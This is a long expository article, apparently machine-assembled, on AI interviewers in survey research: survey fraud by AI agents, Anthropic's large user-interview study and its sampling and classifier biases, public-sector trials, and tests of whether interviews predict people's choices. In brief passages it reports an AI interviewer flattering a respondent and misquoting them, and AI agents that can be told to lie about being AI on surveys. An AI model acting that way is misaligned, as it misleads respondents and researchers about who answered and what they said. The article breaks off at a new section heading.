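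This shows what agents can do, but not how many take part in real studies. In the largest field measurement, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, researchers examined about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not human. They flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, while AI agents that took the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures, so the researchers think most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

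In a test, the detection tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. False alarms in the field must be rare, since the tool flagged so few responses there. The number of agents it missed is harder to know, because someone could build an agent that behaves differently from the five tested.

Prolific developed the tool and paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outside researchers can't check it. Rothschild and colleagues, one of whom works for Prolific, make a similar complaint about Westwood's unpublished code. Even if the low rate was accurate at the time, it could rise quickly. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, said he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

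When Xu and Malkin tested browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to complete surveys meant for people. A direct question about AI use is therefore worth including, although it won't stop someone who tells their agent to lie.

### Follow-ups and speech as safeguards

Follow-up questions can expose a respondent who has pasted in a vague answer and can't elaborate. They are much less effective if the respondent also pastes the follow-up questions into a chatbot, which can invent details such as a night shift, a ward and an argument with a colleague within seconds. The resulting transcript would score well for length, relevance and specificity.

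An interview with ten or more replies gives researchers more behaviour to examine. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use is visible in patterns across all of a respondent's answers as well as in single ones. Real people in the German study wrote less and less as they went on, so ten long, polished replies in a row would be a reason to look at the typing record. They wouldn't prove that the respondent used AI, because some people enjoy writing.

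Respondents can't paste answers into a spoken interview, and Tirumala and colleagues cite evidence that recording interviews helps limit fraud. But a respondent can read a chatbot's answer aloud, and an AI agent can use the same speech synthesis as the interviewer. None of the rates above comes from spoken AI interviews, so it is unclear how much speech protects against fraud.

Requiring speech also drives away real people, which can do more harm than the fraud it prevents. Suppose 5% of the hospital's respondents were fake and all of them claimed to be satisfied. If half the real nurses were satisfied, the fake responses would raise the reported satisfaction rate from 50% to 52.5%, whereas dropout raised it to 61.5% in the earlier example. The hospital could keep most fake respondents out by sending each nurse a personal link, and let the nurses choose whether to speak or type.

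## Mass interviews by AI companies and public bodies

A company with millions of users can recruit respondents by putting an invitation in its product. Anthropic did this in December 2025 and kept 80,508 interviews, about 140 times as many as Wuttke and colleagues analysed in Germany. Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. Public bodies have published far less about their own AI interviews.

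### From 1,250 professionals to 80,508 users

Anthropic (2025) first tested its interviewer on 1,250 people from online crowdwork platforms, all of whom had another main job. A thousand came from a general mix of occupations, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science. Researchers gave Claude their goals, their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted the questions and the researchers edited them. Claude then interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes and later helped analyse the transcripts. Including the hypotheses was risky because it could have led Claude to draft questions that favoured the answers the researchers expected.

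Almost all participants (97.6%) rated their satisfaction with the format at 5 or more out of 7. They may have described their own use of AI inaccurately. About 65% said they mainly used AI to collaborate on tasks and 35% said they mainly handed tasks over to it, but Anthropic's records of Claude use showed an almost even split (47% and 49%). The comparison is loose because the interview figures are shares of people and the Claude figures are shares of tasks, probably done by different people. Anthropic adds that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which the records would not show. It published the transcripts with participants' consent, so other researchers can analyse them.

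For the larger study, Anthropic showed a pop-up to people with personal Claude accounts who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. According to an appendix quoted in *Compacting*, by the newsletter writer benn, 112,846 people gave interviews, and Anthropic discarded about 32,000 of the interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". The remaining interviews came from 159 countries and were in 70 languages.

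The interviewer asked what people had last used a chatbot for, what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. It then asked whether AI might develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Follow-up questions depended on the answers.

A software developer who took part published the whole conversation in *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer praised about half of the developer's answers, calling one "beautifully articulated" and part of another "a profound insight". The developer also described being "lost in a pretty bad mental space" after a chatbot had encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities, which the interviewer misquoted as "losing your sense of self".

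The developer raised that experience only at the end, when the interviewer asked if it had missed anything. The earlier question about unwelcome developments had led to a discussion of tools that need too little human input. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but it is a good reason to always end with an open question.

### How Claude sorted the answers

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude assigned each person one main wish and as many concerns as they had raised. The most common were:

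| Main wish | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better, more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with organizing life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Gaps in law and oversight | 14.7% |

About 11% had no concerns, and 6.7% worried about uncontrollable AI or human extinction. Claude also rated each person's overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or higher.

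These percentages depend on what Claude looked for and which parts of the interviews it searched. Claude found that 27% of people mentioned unreliability in their answers to the question about concerns. When it searched entire interviews for unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, the figure was 37%. Anthropic validated its classifiers by hand, but its main article doesn't report their error rates.

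The follow-up questions also shaped the main finding, which is that people want AI to help them live better and not just work faster. Many began by talking about productivity. The interviewer then asked what achieving their vision would make possible, and people mentioned things like cooking with their mother. If an interviewer keeps asking what something is for, people will connect almost any practical wish to family, freedom or happiness, though these may well be what they care about most. Anthropic could show how much the follow-up questions mattered by having Claude classify each person's answers before and after them.

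Anthropic also found that hopes and fears often occur in the same person. It measured how much more often people mentioned a benefit and a related harm together than they would by chance:

co-occurrence = share mentioning both / (share mentioning the benefit × share mentioning the harm)

For example, 16% of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. If the two were unrelated, about 1.9% would have mentioned both. Nearly 6% did, about three times as many.

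Some of this could be because some people talk more than others. Suppose half the respondents are talkative and mention every topic at 1.5 times the average rate, while the other half mention every topic at 0.5 times. Hopes and fears would then co-occur at (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25 times the rate expected by chance, even if no hope had any connection with any fear. That is well short of 3, but closer to the 1.6 Anthropic found for its weakest pair.

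Anthropic acknowledges that asking people for a vision first and then for things contrary to it may have encouraged them to describe such tensions. It argues that this would have produced similar co-occurrence for every pair, but the figures varied from 1.6 to 3. This argument isn't fully convincing, because some wishes have a more obvious downside than others, and people who are asked for a downside will mention the obvious ones most. A better test would ask half the respondents about their concerns first.

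### A company asking about its own product

People who tried Claude and gave up on it were unlikely to see the invitation. This matters most for the 81% who said that AI had taken a step towards their vision. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* treats that figure as a sign that AI delivers more than its critics suggest. But suppose 100 people try AI and only half get something they want from it. If 90% of that half and 20% of the others keep using it, 55 users remain, and 45 of them, or 82%, would say AI had delivered.

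Discarding very short interviews may have added to the bias, because people with little enthusiasm for AI often have little to say about it. The global averages are also weighted heavily toward the West, with about 23,000 respondents from North America and 24,000 from Europe, compared with roughly 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. With 80,508 interviews, chance would shift a percentage by only about a third of a point, so the main uncertainty comes from the people missing from the sample.

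The interviewer was Claude and introduced itself as an AI from Anthropic, so some people may have found it awkward to say that Claude had let them down. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the first 1,250 interviews that people may have answered differently because an AI was asking them about AI. According to Anthropic's privacy terms, the interviewer could also draw on earlier conversations with users who had turned on Claude's Memory feature. It may therefore have asked those users better-informed questions, and those who knew about the feature may have had less reason to feel anonymous.

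Claude also sorts the answers, so the classifier may repeat the interviewer's mistakes. If the interviewer introduces the phrase "losing your sense of self" into a transcript, a classifier that interprets people the same way may accept that description. A human coder or another company's model would be more likely to flag it.

The choice of scale can also favour the company without dishonesty. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to rate, from the same interviews, how much AI had raised each person's productivity. On its seven-point scale, 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains. The average was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". The scale has five levels for gains but only one for losses, so someone who wasted an hour and someone who lost a client would both score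 1. About 42% of people gave no clear indication either way.

Claude inferred respondents' productivity, occupation and career stage from what they mentioned, since nobody had asked about these directly. Anthropic recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* objects that Anthropic's own staff analysed what self-selected users had told the company's product.

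That conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Anthropic also reported plenty of unflattering results, including complaints that Claude encouraged delusions and the finding that people whose work sped up the most worried more about their jobs than those with smaller gains. Independent checks would be cheap. People who don't work for Anthropic could classify 500 randomly chosen transcripts, which would be enough to estimate their rate of disagreement with Claude to within about four percentage points. Another company's model could interview a random share of the respondents.

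Outside access is improving slowly. Anthropic's terms for interviews after 23 March 2026 let it share responses with outside researchers and journalists, depending on respondents' choices. In a separate pilot, Anthropic gave three research groups aggregate data on how people use Claude, but the groups cannot use this data to check the interviews.

### What only a large open study can do

The best argument for mass interviews is that people can bring up things the researchers didn't think of. A former butcher in Chile described starting a business after touching a computer only two or three times, which no reasonable questionnaire would have listed as an option. A mute worker in Ukraine described building a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk to friends. A study of 30 people would probably have missed both.

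AI interviewers also make it easier to work in many languages, because an AI can switch whenever the respondent does, while a company that hires human interviewers for 70 languages has to train and supervise them all. The size of the study lets researchers look at small groups. Anthropic reported, for instance, that educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to say they had seen thinking skills decline. Such comparisons are probably more reliable than the overall percentages, although selection can affect them too.

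The number of interviews may also explain some of the apparently unusual candour. In the appendix quoted by benn, Anthropic says that people told the AI about grief, mental health crises and failed relationships that its human researchers rarely hear about. If one person in 200 would volunteer such a story to any interviewer, 80,508 interviews would contain about 400 of them, while a researcher who talked to 30 people would usually hear none.

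*Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026) argues that these interviews produce qualitative data but are not qualitative inquiry, because an AI has no positionality and cannot practise reflexivity. Positionality is a human researcher's background and beliefs, which affect what they ask, what they notice and what people tell them. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more easily about debt to an interviewer who did too. Good researchers practise reflexivity by examining how their own assumptions affect the work and telling readers about it.

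Their argument is strongest for long, personal research, where interviewers can earn trust through a shared background. It is weaker for a 12-minute conversation about chatbots, where few human interviewers would build much of a relationship either. They also say that an AI can only act within the limits its designers set, but in the published transcript the AI spends several turns following up the developer's own image of conducting an orchestra.

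Their criticism about openness is harder to answer. Anthropic named some of its core questions but didn't publish the instructions behind the follow-ups, so readers can't judge how those instructions affected the answers. An AI has no life history to reflect on, but its makers can publish its prompt and explain their choices. That would give readers more exact information about the interviewer than they get about a human one.

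AI interviews also raise the question of whether people will listen to the answers. benn compares the study with the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, for which almost 400 people spent up to two years planning, interviewing and writing about 60,000 participants. Some of those researchers said the work had changed how they saw their own country. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to read Anthropic's interviews. In *Qui pose la question ?*, Guillaud (2026) recounts the columnist Sarah O'Connor's worry that researchers will stop reading what people said and see only a smooth machine-written analysis.

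### The survey of the American public

Anthropic has also surveyed people who don't use Claude. Anthropic (2026) reports the first Anthropic Public Record, an online survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over that the polling company YouGov ran from 1 November to 11 December 2025. It used closed questions and no AI interviewer. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity within each state, and the results are weighted to match the population. People choose to join YouGov's panel, so the sample isn't truly random, but it represents the public far better than one recruited through a pop-up in Claude.

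The two studies give very different pictures of what people fear:

| | Interviews with Claude users | Survey of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about jobs | 22% (25% in North America) | 64% |
| Worried about losing the ability to think for themselves | 16% | 56% |

Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. The survey listed 20 possible harms and counted everyone who was at least somewhat worried about each. The interviewer asked an open question, so its count included only people who thought of jobs themselves and considered them worth mentioning. An open question is better for finding out what is on people's minds than for measuring how many share a worry, which a list does better.

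The wording also affected the hopes people reported. In the survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes from a list of 17. In the interviews, only 9.4% of people had a main wish about solving society's problems, a category that included disease. The interviewer had asked what AI could do "for you", which invites a personal answer.

The survey also shows that a study limited to AI users can underestimate public concern about job losses. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Only 15% of all respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. If Anthropic wants to know what the public thinks of its plans, it also needs to hear from people who have never used Claude.

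### Trials by public bodies and charities

Public consultation is an obvious use for AI interviewers, but there seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which a government or city interviewed residents this way and reported how many took part, what it cost, what an independent evaluation found and how the interviews affected the decision. The documented projects are trials or cover only part of the process.

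The British foundation Nesta has described its trials in the most detail. Its *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?* describes almost 200 AI interviews that Nesta and the consultancy BIT carried out within weeks in 2024. Many answers were only a few words long, and the chatbot often failed to ask for more. Some participants treated the interview as a test and looked up answers with ChatGPT. Looked-up answers would be a serious problem for a government trying to find out how well people understood one of its schemes.

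Nesta's researchers thought that a single human interview could produce as many valuable insights as dozens of AI interviews. This was their impression, not the result of a blind comparison. The AI interviews were also shorter, lasting about 15 minutes, while human interviews usually take between 30 minutes and an hour.

Nesta later tried a system that accepts voice notes as well as text and lets people choose their language. Its technology director, Mallory Durran, told O'Connor that people who didn't speak English as a first language gave the AI much richer information than they gave in face-to-face interviews. Durran gave no figures, and the improvement could come from the choice of language, the voice notes, a better model or different participants. If the finding holds up, it would be a strong reason for a council to use such a system.

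Nesta's *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups* is more cautious. Nesta showed five parents of young children in London a prototype with questions that became more sensitive, up to stress and experiences of birth. Nesta asked how they would feel about answering such questions, but did not ask them to share their own experiences. The parents generally saw the AI as safe and non-judgmental. But there were only five of them, recruited through existing contacts and keen to help, so their responses can't show how a mother with postnatal depression would react.

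The team and its partners also listed more than 50 possible consequences, good and bad. One of the biggest risks was that a parent might reveal something distressing, believing that the bot would act on it. Nesta therefore planned for a human to review concerning answers and for the bot to explain clearly what it could not do. Nesta hoped to reach about 200 parents instead of the usual 20 to 30.

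Christodolo, in *AI to scale qualitative research*, describes AI interviews with staff at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust that was planning an intranet for more than 23,600 staff. The digital agency Torchbox built the voice interviewer, Sonar. Koehler, Christodolo and colleagues explain how it works in *How we built an AI interviewer to scale user research*, but they developed it, so their account isn't an independent evaluation.

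The UK government's AI tool Consult analyses the responses people send to consultations, but doesn't interview anyone. In May and June 2025, Nesta ran 18 workshops in which 144 people weighed the tool's benefits against its risks. Such workshops can show whether the public would accept the tool, but testing whether its summaries are accurate requires comparing them with the original responses.

In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing interviewing and summarizing together. They had a chatbot interview 1,058 American adults about AI and the economy, then used a language model to extract themes. They also ran a similar analysis on millions of Reddit posts. The method recovered many of the themes in established policy reports, along with some concerns specific to particular communities. Eleven policy researchers who tried an early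 version on Reddit posts saw it as a quick but rough aid.

Comparing themes with existing reports can show that a method finds what experts already know. It is less useful for judging a theme missing from those reports, which could be a discovery or a mistake, and in a consultation these unexpected themes may matter most.

### How a minority view disappears

Suppose a council wants to build a road in a town of 50,000 people. The road would cut off the only step-free route to the bus for 1,000 of them. The council advertises an AI interview on its website, has a language model summarize the answers and gives councillors a list of every theme raised by at least 1% of respondents.

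| Stage | What happens | What remains of the minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 4% of other residents take part, but only 2% of those affected | 20 people out of 1,980 |
| Interviewing | The guide covers traffic, noise and parking, and 12 of the 20 bring up the route themselves | 12 people |
| Summarizing | The model gives each person one main theme and files eight of the 12 under "public transport" | 4 people under "disabled access", or 0.2% |
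| Deciding | Councillors see only themes above 1% | Nothing |

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Each step looks reasonable, and the final summary would accurately describe what most people said. Reading a few transcripts probably wouldn't help. An official who read 50 at random would have only about a 26% chance of finding at least one that mentioned the route, compared with 97% for 500 transcripts.

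The council could prevent most of the loss. It could contact disability groups directly and offer telephone or human interviews, since Nesta warns that AI interviews can exclude people who lack the technology or are nervous about it. The interviewer could ask everyone, "Who might be worse off because of the road?" The model could assign several themes to each answer, as Claude did for concerns but not for wishes.

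The 1% threshold is the worst of these choices, because an objection raised in a consultation can matter however few people raise it. If a single resident points out that the road would flood, the council needs to know. Councillors should therefore get a list of every distinct objection, with the original words attached, and separate figures on how common each one is. Those figures would describe the whole town only if they came from a properly drawn sample.

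### Interviewing people and mediating between them

The council couldn't learn what residents might agree on from even a perfect summary of 1,980 interviews. Each person talks to the AI alone, so they never hear that a neighbour would lose the route to the bus. Some drivers might accept a slower road if they knew this.

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses a language model to help small groups find common ground. Each member writes down an opinion on a question, and the model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. The members rank the drafts and criticize the top-ranked one, which the model then revises. In the researchers' experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators more often than not.

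A mediator can also lose a minority view by finding words vague enough for everyone to accept. "The road should be accessible to all" might win unanimous support without saving the route. But the people affected could at least see the draft and object before it reached the council. A consultation based on interviews could also send respondents the draft summary and ask what is missing. Asking whether they agree would be less useful, because people readily approve an AI's account of their views.

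## Tests of whether interviews predict what people do and choose

An interview that predicts what people later say or do has passed a stricter test than one that gets long answers or good ratings. Results so far range from clear success to no benefit, depending largely on what researchers tried to predict.

### Financial choices eight months later

Finance theory implies that households should put some of their wealth into shares, which earn more on average than safer savings, yet many own none. Records of who invests don't show why, because high costs, fear of losses and pessimism about returns would all have the same result. In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) asked non-investors for their reasons.

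In August and September 2023, an AI interviewer running on GPT-4 held half-hour text chats with Americans from the online panel Prolific. The first version of the paper used participants' effort and satisfaction as signs of quality. Participants wrote about 40 words per answer, their answers did not get shorter as the interview went on, and 82% rated the experience positively. The revised version, based on 381 interviews, adds a test of behaviour.

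In the interviews, people first gave the reasons at the top of their minds, while their mental models, or broader ideas of how investing works, consistently emerged later. The most prominent was an "active investing" model. The name suggests a belief that owning shares means picking and trading them, rather than buying a fund and leaving it alone. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, half of them stock owners, this model differed systematically between owners and non-owners.

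Chopra and Haaland also gave 384 other people six fixed open questions that followed the interview's topic guide and began with the same question. In their 2025 registry entry for the study, they write that the interviews did better than standard open questions "by broadening the set of measurable phenomena". But the fixed-question group answered in November 2024, more than a year after the interviews, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two formats. Some of the difference could come from who took part, or from changes in the stock market between the two dates.

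The behavioural test took place in May 2024, when 266 of the 381 interviewees (70%) returned. The researchers measured their demand for insurance against losing money, how much they would pay for an investment course and what they believed about the performance of actively managed funds. All three measures had money at stake. Interviewees' answers predicted their economic behaviour about eight months later. This makes it less likely that the interviews were "cheap talk", or statements that have no consequences for the speaker and may mean nothing.

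A link like this can be real and still be a poor guide to what any one person will do. Suppose half of the 266 had mentioned a fear of losses, and 60% of them bought the insurance, compared with 40% of the others. That gap would be more than three times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But a researcher who guessed each person's decision from whether they mentioned this fear would still be wrong 40% of the time.

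The study also can't show whether the AI's probes improved the prediction, because the registry lists no behavioural follow-up for the people who answered fixed questions. The follow-up tested "selected interview codes", and Chopra and Haaland registered the study in December 2024, after they had collected these data. Registration therefore can't rule out that they chose the codes that happened to predict behaviour.

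### Accuracy and self-consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict individual answers. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 US adults each spent about two hours talking to a voice AI about their lives and their views on society. The interview guide had 99 scripted questions from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, and the AI added an average of 82 follow-ups. Each respondent spoke roughly 6,500 words.

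They then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

For the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to build a digital twin of each person from the transcript. On the General Social Survey, a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the exact option the person chose.

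People don't always agree with themselves, so a twin's mistake may reflect a person who wavers. To allow for this, Park and colleagues define

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's own consistency on retest

Suppose a twin correctly predicts 105 of a nurse's 150 answers, or 70%. Two weeks later, the nurse repeats 120 of the original answers, or 80%. The normalized accuracy is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, so the twin predicts the nurse's answers 87.5% as well as the nurse repeats them.

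In the study, twins built from interviews were right 69.4% of the time, and people repeated 79.5% of their answers. Dividing the first average by the second gives 0.87. An earlier version of the paper gave a headline figure of 85%, which newer work such as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still quotes.

These ratios sound more impressive than they are. A guesser who knew nothing about the individual and always picked the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, which already gives a ratio of 0.75. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between this guess and the retest the interview covers:

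(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

By this measure, the interview gets halfway.

Retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit on a twin's accuracy either. If someone would say "yes" to a question on 80% of occasions and "no" on the rest, two of their answers would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A twin that always said "yes" would be right 80% of the time, giving it a normalized accuracy of 0.80/0.68 = 1.18. A ratio close to 1 therefore doesn't mean there is nothing left to learn about the person.

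The benefit of an interview also depended on the outcome:

| Information given to the model | Survey answers correct | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in economic games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and political leaning | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
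| Person's own retest | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

In one of the games, the player divides $5 between themselves and another participant. Interviews did not improve predictions of such choices. The twins' average error was the same as that from predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. Claude searched 200 people's transcripts for clues to how they would play and found a basis for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. The twins' choices also tended to be closer than real people's to the one that would earn the most.

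The twins also exaggerated people's reactions. In five psychology experiments, the effects among interview twins were typically about five times as large as among the real participants. Among twins given only demographic information, they were about eight times as large.

Five of the researchers now have a stake in companies that simulate people, although they collected the data before those companies existed. Their negative result on the games is more convincing because it goes against that interest. The positive results would benefit from independent replication.

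### Overlapping questions and no static interview

An interview that asks about someone's job helps predict their survey answers about that job. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that the interview had also asked, such as whether the person was born in the United States. Including them would have raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

Some overlap remained because people mention many things in a two-hour interview. Claude judged that interviewees had stated the answers to 10.5% of the remaining questions and had stated or implied the answers to 41.4%. For example, someone who had been on disability for about 17 years presumably had no supervisor at work. The figures were lower for political attitudes and votes, at 2% and 26%.

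Much of the interview twins' success came from facts and attitudes close to what people had talked about. This is a legitimate source of accuracy, since interviews are meant to get people to volunteer such things. Overlap doesn't explain all of the success, because interview twins still beat demographic ones by 5 points on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied.

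The interview could also have influenced the survey answers that followed, making them easier to predict. This effect seems either small or long-lasting, because the twins still matched 68.5% of the answers people gave two weeks later.

A bigger gap is that nobody answered the scripted questions without the follow-ups, so the study can't show what the AI's probes added. They may not have added much, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. Ordinary survey answers predicted as well as the interview, although the model had the advantage of seeing answers to closely related questions in the same survey. A conventional statistical model that learned from other participants' answers reached 72.6% without any interview. Deng and colleagues did include a static interview in their marketing experiment and found that it produced equally accurate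 twins.

### Twenty-five dilemmas

Su, Liu and Hu tested choices between conflicting values in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026). An AI interviewed 46 adults, most of them in their twenties, who typed their answers for about an hour. It asked ten open questions on topics such as fears, coping with stress and value conflicts, then three to five follow-ups about whatever seemed unclear, emotional or characteristic of the person.

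Everyone then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who repeatedly cancels. Most offered three or four courses of action, seven used a five-point scale and one asked for a ranking. GPT-5 tried to predict each person's answers from different parts of the transcript:

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |
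| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 0.392 |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 with the full transcript | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 0.388 |

Predictions made with the full transcript were only 0.8 percentage points better than predictions made with no information, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 4.1. Picking the most popular answer did slightly better than either.

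To test whether adaptive follow-up questions helped, Su and colleagues also gave 26 of the participants four fixed ones. One asked them to name a rule they usually followed and describe a time they had broken it. Accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison slightly favoured the adaptive follow-ups, because the fixed questions and answers were typically about a quarter shorter. Participants also answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, which may have affected their answers.

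The adaptive follow-ups did help GPT-5 predict personality type. It had two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality scheme. It was right for 15 of the 46 people (33%) with the ten main answers and for 25 (54%) with the follow-ups. Among the 26 people who answered both adaptive and fixed follow-ups, it was right for 17 with the adaptive ones and 12 with the fixed ones.

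Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies". A trait is a general tendency, while a decision policy determines what someone does when two considerations conflict. A nurse might convincingly describe being honest and loyal to colleagues. But if a friend on the ward makes a medication error, honesty favours reporting it and loyalty favours a private word, so knowing that the nurse has both traits isn't enough to predict what the nurse will do.

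The evidence about traits is weaker than the evidence about decisions. Myers-Briggs types are coarse, and some people reported two types because they were unsure. On the Big Five, a more established set of personality traits, the follow-ups raised the share of correct high-or-low judgments only from 0.604 to 0.617. The much larger study by Park and colleagues gives better evidence that interviews reveal traits, because interview twins predicted Big Five scores clearly better than demographic twins did.

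### What the transcripts lacked

A wrong prediction could mean that the transcript lacked the necessary information or that GPT-5 failed to use it. Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 investigate all 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 made from full transcripts on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. Claude saw the transcript, the person's real answer and GPT-5's prediction and reasoning, and had to support its judgments with exact quotations.

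| Reason for the wrong prediction | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| No evidence in the interview distinguished the person's choice from the others | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 overlooked the relevant passage | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 failed to combine passages from different parts of the interview | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 cited the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion | 6.8% |

In the last group, GPT-5 tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and meet every obligation. It predicted that people would try to repair things with the friend who kept cancelling, but they had withdrawn or set a boundary instead.

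In this audit, Claude found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of 60 correct predictions, compared with 15% of the wrong ones. Knowing the right answer can make evidence for it easier to see, so the researchers ran a second audit in which Claude saw the transcripts and questions but not the answers or predictions.

This blind audit found relevant evidence in 52% of the 782 combinations of a person and a dilemma. The two audits are less inconsistent than they seem, because the first covered only errors and excluded passages that supported the wrong prediction as strongly as the real answer. Most of the evidence was also weak. In just nine cases, the person had said something explicit about the kind of situation in the dilemma.

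GPT-5 was right 43.1% of the time when the transcript contained evidence and 41.0% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. When Claude found evidence, the option it judged the evidence to favour was the person's real choice in 35% of cases, while the most popular answer was right in 48% of the same cases.

### Reasons for caution

With only 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit. The researchers wrote the dilemmas themselves, adapting them from published experiments, and participants' choices had no consequences for them. Models also did both audits. A second model, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, agreed with Claude on 91% of the labels in the first audit and 81% of the judgments about evidence in the second. No human settled the disagreements or checked whether both models made the same mistakes.

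The instructions to GPT-5 may have hidden some of the interview's value. With a transcript, it had to rely on what the person had said and could not use outside common sense. With no information, it answered as an ordinary person would. The loss of common sense could therefore have offset what the interview added. A fairer test would let the model start from the most popular answer and change it only when the interview gives a good reason.

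Su and colleagues also did not retest participants, so it is unknown how often people would have repeated their own answers. Five pairs of dilemmas each posed the same trade-off through two different stories, and participants took the same side only 32.6% of the time. This suggests that some people had no settled rule for an interview to discover. It doesn't replace a retest, because a different story can be a good reason for a different choice.

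If people would repeat 80% of their answers, GPT-5's accuracy with no information would be about 41 points below their own consistency. An improvement of 4.1 points, the top of the interval, would close only a tenth of that gap. If they would repeat only 50%, the same improvement would close 38% of the gap, not far below the half that interviews closed on the General Social Survey. The result shows that this interview didn't noticeably help GPT-5, but not how much any interview could have helped.

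### Attitudes, behaviour and conflicting values

Interview length probably doesn't explain why one study succeeded and the other failed. Park and colleagues' twins remained fairly accurate with a fifth of the transcript, or about 24 minutes of conversation. Their results suggest that the type of outcome matters, because the same model, using the same people's interviews, successfully predicted their attitudes but not their behavior in economic games.

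Interviews predict attitudes well when they cover related subjects, because people often state the answer or strongly hint at it. They can also help to predict behaviour, as Chopra and Haaland's interviews about not investing did for choices on the same subject. By contrast, the economic games and the dilemmas involved situations that the interviews had hardly covered, and made people choose between things they might value equally, such as money and fairness.

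This explanation needs testing, because the studies also measured success differently. Chopra and Haaland looked for links across a group, which is easier than predicting each person's choice. Individual predictions from their interviews might not have been much more accurate than always guessing the most popular answer either.

Su and colleagues suggest asking people about short scenarios that resemble the decision being predicted, and about what they have done rather than what they believe in. A hospital that wants to know which nurses would cover a colleague's shift at short notice could ask each nurse what happened the last time someone asked them to. General questions about values would probably reveal less, which also matters for methods designed to elicit values. But the four fixed follow-ups already asked about real compromises and broken rules without improving the predictions, so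 the scenarios may have to be very close to the actual decision.

The hospital could test this by asking half its nurses, chosen at random, about past requests and the other half about their values, then recording who accepts the next ten requests. It should compare the predictions from both sets of answers with the assumption that every nurse does what most do. Recording ten requests per nurse instead of one would also show how consistent each nurse is. Until such tests succeed, Su and colleagues advise against letting an AI agent make value-laden decisions for someone based on an interview without checking with that person first.

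## Using interviews to gather values for training AI

A developer who trains one model for millions of people needs a description of good behaviour that a training process can use and that the people affected would accept. The developer doesn't need to predict how each person would resolve a dilemma, which interviews have so far failed to do.

### What the training data has to supply

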